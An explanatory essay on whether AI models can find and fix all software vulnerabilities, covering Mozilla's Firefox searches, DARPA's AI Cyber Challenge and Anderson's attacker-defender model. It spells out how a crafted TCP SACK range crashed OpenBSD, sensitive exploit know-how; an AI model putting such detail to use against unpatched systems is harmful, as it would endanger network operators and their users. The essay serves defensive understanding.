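# Whether advanced AI can make computer systems secure or complexity will keep them insecure

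## What a vulnerability is and what it means for a system to be secure

Computer security is the practice of keeping a computer system from doing what its owner forbids, such as handing over private files, running a stranger's program or shutting down on an outsider's command. Much of the work concerns software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let someone make the system do these things. For decades people found vulnerabilities slowly, by reading code and running tools that caught only some kinds of mistakes. In 2025 and 2026, AI models began to find them in large numbers in software that experts had examined repeatedly, and many were ten or twenty years old. Security engineers disagree about whether that search can ever make systems secure, partly because they use the word "secure" in at least four ways.

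### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave differently from what its makers intended. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. Most bugs, such as a misplaced button, are not vulnerabilities. By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service for open-source software, had helped developers fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs, or about four other bugs for every vulnerability, according to *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026).

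Official definitions of a vulnerability cover more than software. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, lists several definitions from the US standards agency NIST, and one includes weaknesses in "system security procedures" and "internal controls". Under that definition, a help desk's practice of resetting passwords for anyone who phones would count as a vulnerability. The argument about AI is mostly about flaws in code.

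An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a vulnerability does not always lead to one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from FFmpeg, a library that most large video services rely on. A programmer made a mistake in 2003 that did no harm until 2010, when a reorganisation of the code turned it into a vulnerability that let a specially built video make FFmpeg write a few bytes outside its proper memory. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, thought an attacker would struggle to build a working exploit from it.

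The attack surface of a system is all the places where an outsider can send it input or otherwise influence it. It can be larger than the owner knows. In OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, Anthropic's researchers found roughly 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code that strangers could reach without logging in, even where the administrator had switched that algorithm off. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) explains that OpenSSH processed the key a visitor offered before checking whether it allowed keys of that type. Later releases made these checks earlier, which cut the code reachable before login by about a fifth in a default build. This was worthwhile even without a known vulnerability in those lines.

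### A flaw from 1998

In November 1998, Niels Provos added a feature to the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. "I had reviewed the code, committed it, and forgotten about it," Provos wrote in *The day after the zero-days* (2026). The code contained a flaw that remained for 27 years.

Selective acknowledgement, or SACK, is a feature of TCP, the protocol that most computers on the internet use to exchange data. TCP numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can report which ones arrived. Originally a receiver could only report that it had everything up to a certain byte, so one lost packet might force the sender to resend everything after it. SACK lets the receiver report separate ranges. The sender keeps a list of "holes", the ranges that the receiver still lacks. When a new report fills a hole, the sender deletes that hole. When a report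 starts beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, the sender adds a new hole at the end.

OpenBSD's code checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start. That was usually harmless by itself, but the code had a second mistake. If one report deleted the only hole in the list and also called for a new one, the code tried to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, which crashed the whole machine. This looked impossible to trigger, because the reported range would have to start both at or below the beginning of the hole and above the highest byte acknowledged, and no number meets both conditions.

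Computer arithmetic made one possible. TCP's sequence numbers have 32 bits, so they run up to about 4.3 billion and then start again at zero. To decide whether *a* comes before *b*, OpenBSD computed *a* − *b* as a signed 32-bit number and checked whether it was negative. This works as long as the two numbers are less than 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) apart. Suppose the only hole starts at byte 1,000, the highest acknowledged byte is 1,010, and an attacker reports a range starting at 2,147,484,653 (1,000 + 2³¹ + 5).

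- Is the start below the hole? The start minus 1,000 is 2³¹ + 5. That is too large for a signed 32-bit number, so it wraps round to a negative value, and the answer comes out as yes.
- Is the start above the highest acknowledged byte? 1,010 minus the start is negative, so the answer is again yes.

The code then deletes the hole, writes to the missing entry and crashes the machine. Anyone who could open a TCP connection to an OpenBSD machine could do this repeatedly. The attack did not give them access to the machine, but firewalls and servers run on OpenBSD, and a crashed firewall can take down a company's network.

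Reuven Plevinsky and Tal Vainshtein of the security company Check Point studied the same function in 2019 and found a different flaw. An attacker could make the list of holes so long that keeping it in order used up the processor, since inserting *n* entries one by one takes on the order of *n*² steps. The flaw is listed as CVE-2019-8460 in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The developers responded by capping the list at 128 holes (Plevinsky and Vainshtein, 2019, *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD*), but the unchecked start remained.

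In early 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview, a new AI model, to look for vulnerabilities in OpenBSD. They ran it in a simple agentic harness, software that lets a model read code, run tests and confirm suspected flaws. Each copy of the model worked in a sealed-off environment with the source code, a short request to find a vulnerability and a different file to focus on, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain one. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the SACK flaw. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure is meaningful only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

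Until then the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about or have had no time to fix. Writers often use the term more loosely. In Shostack + Associates' *Vulnerability Finding*, Adam Shostack calls such use meaningless marketing, since every vulnerability is new to someone on the day it becomes known. The term is useful when it means that the people who could repair the flaw do not know about it.

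A patch is a change to software that repairs a flaw. The one that OpenBSD (2026) issued on 25 March altered three lines. The code now ignores any report whose start lies before the oldest byte still awaiting acknowledgement, and it adds a hole only when there is an entry to attach it to. Anthropic announced the discovery on 7 April, so administrators who install patches automatically had a two-week lead. Other users faced a patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it, during which an attacker can read the fix to learn the flaw.

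OpenBSD's developers filed this as a "reliability fix", not a security fix, as Plura notes in *OpenBSD 7.9*, and their notice carries no CVE number. They treat some other crashes the same way. For example, they list a March 2026 repair to an XML library under "reliability", although it closes three flaws that do have CVE numbers. A crash that any stranger can cause remotely is a vulnerability by the definition above, but a count of only entries marked "security", or only CVEs, would have missed this one. Arguments that rest on such totals can therefore omit real vulnerabilities.

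### How people searched before AI

Code review, in which a person reads the program and reasons about it, is the oldest method. A good reader can work out what the code is for and notice where it fails to do that. But reviewers' attention is limited. In Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, Provos says most hackers would not have bothered with his old code because they would have assumed others had already picked it over. Reviewers can also miss flaws in code they read closely. In the Check Point study, two specialists looking for flaws in the right function found one and missed another.

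Static analysis uses a program to examine code without running it. Early tools searched for suspicious patterns, while later ones trace how data from outside flows through a program towards dangerous operations. These tools raise many false alarms. *Memoir* (2026) cites studies in which more than half of the warnings on real projects were often false. But *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* (2024) tested eight tools on more than 180,000 test cases and found that they missed flaws more often than they raised false alarms.

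The two results are compatible because flaws are rare in real code. If a tool catches every flaw but wrongly flags one harmless function in a hundred, and one function in a thousand has a flaw, about ten of every eleven warnings will be false. Engineers who must check each warning by hand soon stop checking, or tune the tool to give fewer warnings and accept that it will miss more flaws.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A crash is strong evidence of a flaw, so there are few false alarms, and OSS-Fuzz now tests more than 1,300 projects this way continuously. But a fuzzer can catch only the flaws its inputs trigger. When Provos used commercial AI models to re-examine his own flaw, he found that only two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion would trigger it, as he explains in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*. Random inputs would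 need some two billion attempts on average, each with the connection in the right state. The FFmpeg flaw required a single video frame cut into 65,536 slices, while ordinary video has a handful. Fuzzing did work on Provos's flaw once someone knew where to look. With some steering from him, the model wrote a fuzzer for that one function, which went through the possible inputs in seconds.

Fuzzing coverage is also patchy. Attackers exploited a flaw in libwebp, the image library in Chrome and Safari, that Google's large fuzzing operation had missed, according to SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*.

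A more serious limit of fuzzing is that it misses mistakes that never cause a crash. If a shop's website shows one customer another customer's invoice, a fuzzer detects nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested this on 21 past bugs in which software broke one of its own implicit rules. When an AI model had to work out the rules from the code, fuzzing with the model's help found none of the bugs, while the model found 11 by reviewing the code. When the researchers supplied the rule, fuzzing found one and review found 20. Memory may have inflated the 11, since Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed by 2024 without seeing any code. But memory would also have helped the matching fuzzing trials, which found none.

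### Four meanings of "secure"

In the strictest sense, a system is secure if it has no vulnerabilities. Whether it meets this standard does not depend on whether anyone has found a vulnerability, so a search that finds none does not prove the system is secure. OpenBSD's networking code was insecure by this standard from November 1998 to March 2026, despite its excellent reputation.

Working engineers more often mean by "secure" that nobody can find a usable vulnerability for less than a certain cost. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes the industry's long-standing aim as making exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets can afford them. Security of this kind depends on the searcher as much as on the system. Provos puts one AI search of a moderately sized codebase at $30 to $150. Models also differ in what they find. The Decoder's *The myth of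 Claude Mythos crumbles* reports tests by two security companies on the SACK flaw in OpenBSD. The first company gave its models the relevant snippet of code, which is far easier than having them find it in an operating system. The open model GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole attack in a single run, while Qwen3 32B called the code "robust to such scenarios". In the second company's test, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw three times out of three and GPT-5.4 never did. OpenBSD's code had not changed, but it became insecure in this sense because searching it became cheap.

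A third meaning is that someone has proved the system correct. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what it must and must not do. Unlike testing, the proof covers every possible input, but only for the properties in the specification and only if its assumptions hold. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, gives the example of a program that provably leaks no secrets as long as the data it runs is safe, and that fetches this data from a trusted website. If criminals take over the website, they can steal the secrets even though the proof is still valid.

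Finally, people call a system secure when nobody has successfully attacked it. OpenBSD's slogan, "Only two remote holes in the default install", is close to this sense, since it is a boast about a record of some thirty years. The project kept the slogan after the SACK repair. Plura thinks the crash has probably never happened outside a test. So the same machines in 2025 were, as far as anyone knows, secure in practice but insecure in the strict sense.

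A system without flaws can also be insecure. An attacker can get into it by talking its administrator out of a password, and most attacks still rely on stolen logins, deception or flaws that are already public. A system may also have avoided breaches only because attackers were busy elsewhere. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted in the Hindustan Times article, expects AI to make it much easier to attack "random pieces of infrastructure that no one was attacking before".

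Some people argue that a program has a finite number of vulnerabilities and that AI will make them easy enough to find that defenders can remove nearly all of them, as Mozilla now says of Firefox. Others argue that systems will stay insecure because they keep growing more complex, no program can answer every question about other programs, and, as Saxe stresses, many of the rules that matter are not written down anywhere.

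The optimists start by defining security in terms of cost, but they expect it to become security in the strict sense, because they think almost no vulnerabilities are left once cheap, thorough searches stop finding them. The sceptics deny that an empty search shows this, and they care most about practical security, meaning whether attackers get in.

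## The argument that AI can find and fix every vulnerability

The best-known case for the optimists comes from Mozilla, which makes the web browser Firefox. In April 2026, the week it released Firefox 150, Mozilla wrote in a post that software has a finite number of defects and that developers were close to being able to find them all. SecurityWeek attributes the post to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

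The claim that AI can find and fix every vulnerability is hard to make about Firefox. The browser runs code from every website a user visits, hundreds of millions of people rely on it, and much of it is C++ code that has built up over decades. Skilled attackers and defenders have studied it for years.

Holley's post is short and leaves some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

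1. A program contains a finite number of vulnerabilities.
2. Attackers had the advantage because skilled people could find vulnerabilities that automated tools could not.
3. AI removes this advantage by finding, cheaply, whatever a skilled person could find.
4. Once developers fix a vulnerability, it is gone for good.
5. Developers can search their code before attackers do.

If all five are true, developers can keep removing vulnerabilities until attackers have almost none to use. Holley argues that defects are finite and that AI closes the gap between people and machines, but assumes without argument that repairs last and that developers can search before attackers do.

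### What has to be true for the argument to work

A program's code is finite, so an unchanged version can contain only a finite number of mistakes. But Firefox changes constantly, and any change can add a vulnerability, so this helps defenders only if they fix vulnerabilities faster than they add them. The flaws must also be simple enough for a search to recognise. Holley thinks they are, because programmers built Firefox in modules so that people could reason about whether each part is correct. In the post's words, the browser is "complex, but not arbitrarily complex". Mozilla had also seen no AI-found bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, so Holley doubts that future models will discover kinds of vulnerability that people cannot understand.

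In a footnote to the post, Holley qualifies this claim, warning that programs may outgrow what people can understand as AI writes more code, and that bugs may then become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Holley therefore wants developers to keep critical software such as browsers and operating systems understandable. Holley's main reason for expecting the search to end would not apply to AI-written code that nobody understands.

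One premise is that attackers have an advantage because they can spend months looking for one flaw, while defenders have to protect the whole program. An attacker could also concentrate on the code that fuzzing covered poorly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe the same imbalance but add that an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender can detect it at each one. Firefox, for example, runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges. An attacker who takes over that process usually needs a second flaw to get out.

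Holley's evidence that AI closes the gap is Mozilla's experience with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla is well placed to compare the model with the best security researchers because it has long studied their work, and it had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people could find and the model could not. But a model that can find every kind of flaw could still miss many individual flaws. A new gap could also open between the strongest models and those that most developers can afford.

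A repair lasts if it removes the whole cause and adds no new flaw. OpenBSD's developers fell short of this in 2019, when they repaired one flaw in the system's SACK code but left another in the same function. The Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, advises developers to use AI to look for variations of a flaw before they release the fix. Attackers can study the fix and start the same search as soon as it is out. A repair also protects only the users who install it.

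Mozilla could search first partly because it had early access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially withheld from the public and offered to a limited group of organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Firefox's source code is public, so attackers can run the same search once they have an equally good model.

In February 2026 defenders had another advantage, because models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, the Firefox flaws it had found and asked it to write exploits. In several hundred runs costing about $4,000 in total, the model exploited only two of the flaws, and only on a test version of the browser without its sandbox. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it, and warned that this advantage was unlikely to last long. By November, a newer OpenAI model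 had written working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model on the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Developers who search for flaws first therefore have less time to fix them than they had in February.

### How the Firefox search works

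Mozilla's engineers had tried AI code review before. They asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and point out vulnerabilities, but the models raised too many false alarms. What changed, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, was that newer models could test their own suspicions inside an agentic harness. Mozilla built its harness on top of the systems it already used for fuzzing. The process has seven steps:

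1. Engineers choose files and functions to search, using their own judgement and automated signals. As in Anthropic's OpenBSD search, each copy of the model gets one file, here in a temporary virtual machine.
2. The model reads the code and looks for a flaw. Its basic instruction is that this part of the code contains a bug, which it should find and demonstrate.
3. It writes a test case that should make Firefox misbehave if the suspicion is right.
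4. It runs the test. If Firefox behaves normally, the model can revise its idea or drop it, so most wrong guesses never reach an engineer.
5. The system compares the remaining findings with known issues and removes duplicates.
6. Engineers assess how serious each finding is. A "high" rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. "Moderate" flaws need unusual steps from the victim, and "low" ones do little harm.
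7. Engineers write, review and test a repair and send it out in a new release.

Running the test makes the search practical because it replaces the model's judgment with a result that anyone can reproduce. Anthropic also recommends testing AI-written repairs, with one check that the flaw no longer occurs and another that the rest of the program still works. Even if a repair passes both, Anthropic does not guarantee that it is good enough to accept without human review.

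Like fuzzing, this method works best on flaws that cause a visible failure. Mozilla rates many findings by the memory errors that the checking tool AddressSanitizer reports when Firefox runs the test.

Finding the flaws is only part of the work. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted reports, tested repairs and managed releases. Mozilla says swapping in a better model is trivial once the system exists, but another project would have to build much of the surrounding process itself.

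In earlier years, researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering objects that its more privileged code relied on. Mozilla responded by making those objects unalterable by default. Its engineers later saw in the logs that the AI had tried this route many times and failed. In this case, the design change helped defenders more than finding and fixing each flaw separately would have.

### What the searches found

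Anthropic's researchers first tested Opus 4.6 on old Firefox vulnerabilities. It reproduced many of them, but it might have learned about them in training, so the researchers then had it look for unknown flaws in the current version of Firefox. They started with the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs websites' code. The model reported a vulnerability after 20 minutes. By the time they had checked and submitted it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

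Anthropic's model went through nearly 6,000 C++ files in two weeks, and the company sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, 22 of them security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Fourteen of the 22 were high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The total is about twelve times what Opus 4.6 found, partly because the model was better and partly because Mozilla had improved its harness and was running it at a larger scale.

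Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outside researchers reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview but went into other releases, a third came from other AI models, and a third from older methods such as fuzzing. Mozilla's AI searches therefore found roughly 345 of the bugs, or about four in five.

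An attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to get past Firefox's defences, so these totals do not mean that there were hundreds of ways to take over a computer through the browser. Mozilla also does not usually try to build an exploit before rating a flaw. It assumes that any serious memory error could be exploitable with enough effort, and prefers to spend the time finding and fixing more flaws.

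In May, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not yet found all the bugs in Firefox. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work. The model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, said that the model found them after Mozilla had hardened the browser with "multiple generations of frontier models". GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 known issues were more serious than Mozilla had thought.

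Some of the 81 may be old flaws that earlier models missed. If so, Mythos Preview's ability to match human researchers in April did not mean that it had found nearly everything they could find. Others may have entered the code after April, in which case Mozilla has to keep searching just to keep its code as secure as it is now. The optimists can fairly answer that OpenAI sent tests and proposed repairs with its reports, and Mozilla soon began fixing the flaws. The finding weakens the claim that the search is nearly over much more than the claim that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

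### Why the numbers do not show a trend

On 27 October Mozilla released Firefox 159, whose security notice had 167 entries. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* counts 108 high-severity flaws, 52 moderate and 7 low. Mozilla's team reported 102 of the 167, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24. Mozilla had changed how it counts, so a higher total than in older notices does not show that Firefox was getting worse.

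Mozilla used to group many bugs that its own team had found under a single CVE number. In Firefox 150, three such numbers covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than the 271 from Mythos Preview because it includes bugs that Mozilla found in other ways. Mozilla announced in *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) that it would now publish a separate entry for every memory-safety flaw it finds itself. Under this method, Firefox 150 could have had more than 300 entries, far more than Firefox 159.

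Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla made the change because it expects the rules for CVE numbers to change. They also warn against measuring security by CVE counts, since companies do not have to assign numbers to flaws they discover themselves. A company that does not disclose these flaws can therefore look safer than one that does.

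Mozilla also switched to releasing a new version every two weeks in September, according to Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité*, so the same number of repairs per month now yields smaller totals per release. The figures may also overlap, because many of the flaws that Mozilla credited to OpenAI, 9 in Firefox 158 and 41 in Firefox 159, may be among the 81 that OpenAI announced in November. Adding 81 to 167 would then count them twice.

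| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Vulnerabilities that one model found | Two weeks in February 2026 |
| 271 | Vulnerabilities that one model found | One release, April 2026 |
| 423 | Security bugs that Mozilla fixed, from all sources | The month of April 2026 |
| 167 | Published entries, from all sources | One release, 27 October 2026 |
| 81 | High-severity vulnerabilities that one model found | Announced 5 November 2026 |

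Releases under the new system are easier to compare. Firefox 161, released on 24 November, fixed 110 vulnerabilities, according to International Business Times Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button*. That is a third fewer than Firefox 159, but the large batch from OpenAI in the earlier release could explain most of the difference. The totals also depend on how hard people searched, so a falling count is good news only if the search was at least as thorough as before.

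### A competition with a known number of flaws

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities Firefox contains, so the share that AI has found is unknown. DARPA, the US military's research agency, avoided this problem in an earlier test, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in real open-source software and challenged teams to build systems that could find and repair them without human help.

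Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours on software from 24 open-source projects, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand, basing them on past vulnerabilities but changing them so that the models could not rely on memorised answers. The systems had to produce an input that triggered a flaw, write a repair that kept the program working and link the two. They lost points for inaccurate submissions, which would waste a real maintainer's time.

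Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43, or 68%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. Some accounts give 77% and 61% for the final because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70. The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

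Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliable engineering explained most of the difference in scores. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, largely because its system kept working throughout. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disrupted two of Team Atlanta's strongest rivals. Accuracy also affected the scores. Only about 32% of Theori's patches were correct, and without the resulting penalty it would have come second instead of third.

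The 86% is probably higher than the share these systems would have found in ordinary software. The organisers scored only projects that already had programs for fuzzing them, and the flaws resembled ones that people had found before. Real vulnerabilities can be in code that no fuzzer reaches or of a kind that nobody thought to plant. On the other hand, today's models are much stronger than those of August 2025. Even so, nine planted flaws got past all seven systems, and this is known only because the organisers had a list of the flaws they planted.

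### ISRG's forecast

For real software, ISRG's best guess is that projects with the means and motivation could use AI to cut their existing vulnerabilities substantially by the end of 2026, "maybe by as much as 95%". Nobody can check this directly without knowing how many vulnerabilities there were to begin with. If a program had 1,000 vulnerabilities, a 95% cut would still leave 50, though attackers would have a much harder time finding one.

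ISRG expects the vast majority of projects that do not search their code extensively with AI to become extremely vulnerable. Some cannot afford the models or lack people to make the repairs, and others cannot get updates to their users quickly. Some maintainers do not want to use AI. Even a project that searches its own code thoroughly may depend on other people's code that nobody has searched. ISRG knows of a few projects in which AI finds few vulnerabilities, and credits their careful choice of technology, testing and limited scope.

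Cheaper searches could narrow the security gap between rich and poor projects. ISRG thinks Firefox and Google's Chrome have probably added vulnerabilities at about the same rate, but Google had far more resources to remove them, so Firefox probably had more left. AI is now helping Firefox's developer, Mozilla, catch up.

ISRG agrees with the optimists that fixing one of a program's *X* vulnerabilities leaves *X* − 1. It adds that developers who reached zero probably could not tell that they had, and that any later change to the program, including a repair, could introduce a new vulnerability.

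## Whether the vulnerabilities in a program can run out

ISRG's arithmetic, in which each repair takes a program from *X* vulnerabilities to *X* − 1, is of little use unless we know how large *X* is. Fixing one flaw removes a sixth of an attacker's options if the program has six, but almost none if it has six thousand. Security researchers argued about which case is typical long before people used AI to look for flaws, and their models and data bear on Mozilla's claim that developers can come close to finding every defect.

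### Sparse or dense

The argument began over government policy. Intelligence agencies such as the US National Security Agency collect zero-days to break into foreign computers. Each one they keep secret also leaves their own country exposed, because everyone uses the same software. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Bruce Schneier (2014) argued that the right policy depends on how many vulnerabilities there are. If they are sparse, an agency that reports one stops every other government and criminal from using it, and developers can eventually fix most of them. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese agencies will mostly hold different ones, and fixing those the Americans found will hardly slow anyone else.

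Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful, yet still wanted the agencies to report nearly all of them. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so two searchers often find the same one. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

Dan Geer, then security chief of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, took the other side, believing that flaws are scarce enough for the supply to shrink. In a speech he later quoted in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (Geer, 2014), he proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market, paying ten times any rival bid, and publish them all. High prices would attract more searchers, and publication would make other countries' stockpiles worthless. The plan works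 only if he is right about scarcity. He could not say how his analysis would change now that machines had begun to write very large web applications, along with the flaws in them.

In a reply on the same mailing list, *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, the security engineer Dan Guido (2015) rejected the choice between sparse and dense, arguing that developers control the density of vulnerabilities through the way they design a program. OpenSSH and the mail server qmail have few flaws because their code changes slowly and does a well-understood job. JavaScript engines, which companies keep rewriting to make them faster, probably gain flaws about as quickly as they lose them.

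Guido suggested using the price of flaws to judge how dense a program is with them. A company that can buy flaws in its own product for $500 each, and fixes more than ten a month, probably has a dense program and should spend its money on redesigning it. If the price rises and fewer flaws are offered for sale, they are becoming scarcer. By this measure Firefox was dense, since Mozilla could buy flaws in it almost at will for under $1,000. Guido also thought that automated searching could, in theory, let the owner of a dense program find nearly all its flaws at once. Mozilla made much the same claim about Firefox more than a decade later.

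### An attacker with a thousand hours

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used a simple model in *Why Information Security is Hard* to show why a large supply of flaws favours the attacker. Suppose that a program has *N* = 1,000,000 bugs and that a tester takes an average of *M* = 1,000,000,000 hours to find any given bug. Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year testing its software. Brian has to keep him out and has 10,000,000 hours a year. Assume for now that an attacker could use any of the bugs.

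In a year Paddy expects to find *N* × 1,000 / *M* = 1 bug. Brian finds any particular bug with probability 1 − e^(−0.01), or just under 1%, so he finds about 9,950 of them. Although he has worked ten thousand times as long as Paddy, he has only about a 1% chance of having found the bug that Paddy will use. Anderson's article gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, ten times what its own rates imply. The corrected figures favour the attacker more. After ten years Paddy has found about ten bugs, and Brian has still missed about nine of them.

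Anderson considered what might reduce Paddy's advantage. If only 1% of bugs matter for security, Paddy needs about a hundred helpers, or other criminals to trade with, but the attack would still take only a hundredth of Brian's effort. A single change might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, prevents a common kind of memory error. Developers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely, but Anderson doubted they would do this soon because it would make the platform harder to write applications for.

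### When both sides search faster

Another possible way out is to use AI to search far more. The attacker can do the same, so suppose that both sides' hours grow by a factor *k*. Paddy then expects to find *N* × 1,000*k*/*M* bugs, and Brian misses any given bug with probability e^(−10,000,000*k*/*M*). The product is the expected number of bugs that Paddy has found and Brian has not.

| Factor *k* | Bugs that Brian has missed | Of these, bugs that Paddy has found |
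|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990,000 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 905,000 | 9 |
| 100 | 368,000 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 0.05 |

At first Brian's extra searching barely reduces the supply of bugs, so the number Paddy finds grows almost in proportion to his hours. It peaks when *k* is 100. After that Brian removes bugs faster than Paddy's extra hours can make up for, but the number Paddy finds does not fall back to its starting level until *k* reaches about 650.

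This extension of Anderson's model is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the real rates are unknown and the calculation assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, that Brian fixes each one instantly, and that developers add no new code. It also gives both sides the same speed-up. If only Brian searched a hundred times faster, Paddy's expected haul would fall from 0.99 to 0.37 without rising first. If only Paddy did, it would rise to 99. A defender who gets a strong model first, as Mozilla did, can therefore avoid much of the dangerous period.

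Slow repairs make the figures worse at every speed, because Paddy can keep using a bug Brian has found until the fix reaches the machine Paddy is attacking.

New code changes the result more, because it keeps adding bugs. If developers add 100,000 bugs a year, Paddy finds about one in 10,000 of them before Brian does, because that is the ratio of their hours. In the long run he gets about ten new bugs a year, however fast the two of them search. Searching faster does mean that Brian finds Paddy's bugs sooner. At the original pace, Brian takes 100 years on average to find a given bug, and at a thousand times that pace he takes about five weeks.

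### When some bugs are much harder to find

The assumption that all bugs are equally hard to find is the least realistic of the three. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, by Brady, Anderson and Ball, examines what happens without it, starting from a puzzle about the reliability of large programs. If a random test has probability *E* of triggering a certain bug, the bug escapes *t* tests with probability e^(−*Et*). If all bugs were alike, a program's failure rate would therefore fall exponentially after enough tests. But E. N. Adams had earlier found that the failure rate of IBM's mainframe operating systems fell much more slowly, in proportion to *K*/*t*, where *K* is a constant. In practice, a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before anyone can expect it to run for 10,000 hours between failures.

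The explanation is that testing removes the easy bugs first. After *t* tests, the bugs that show up much more often than once in *t* tests are mostly gone, and those that show up much less often rarely cause a failure. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs with a rate close to 1/*t*. Suppose that there are about as many bugs that appear once in a thousand tests as once in ten thousand, once in a hundred thousand, and so on. There will then always be a fresh group near 1/*t*. In symbols, if the density of bugs with rate *ε* is *K*/*ε*, the failure rate is

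∫ *ε* × (*K*/*ε*) × e^(−*εt*) d*ε* = *K*/*t*.

Under this law, each tenfold increase in testing finds the same number of new bugs. If *K* is 100, going from 1,000 to 10,000 tests finds about 230 new bugs, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 finds another 230. A developer who doubles the testing budget every year keeps finding bugs at a steady rate, with no sign that they are running out.

The law also removes the rise and fall in the table above. If Brian has searched for *t* hours and Paddy for *a* hours, Paddy can expect to find about *K* × *a*/*t* bugs that Brian has missed. Multiplying both *t* and *a* by *k* doesn't change this number, because *k* cancels. With *K* = 10,000 and the original hours, Paddy expects one bug, and he still expects one when both sides work a thousand times faster. In a later paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson concluded more generally that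 anything that makes flaws easier for everyone to find, such as publishing the source code, helps attackers and defenders equally. The advantage then depends on differences between them, such as which side hears of a new technique first or how willing the vendor is to ship repairs.

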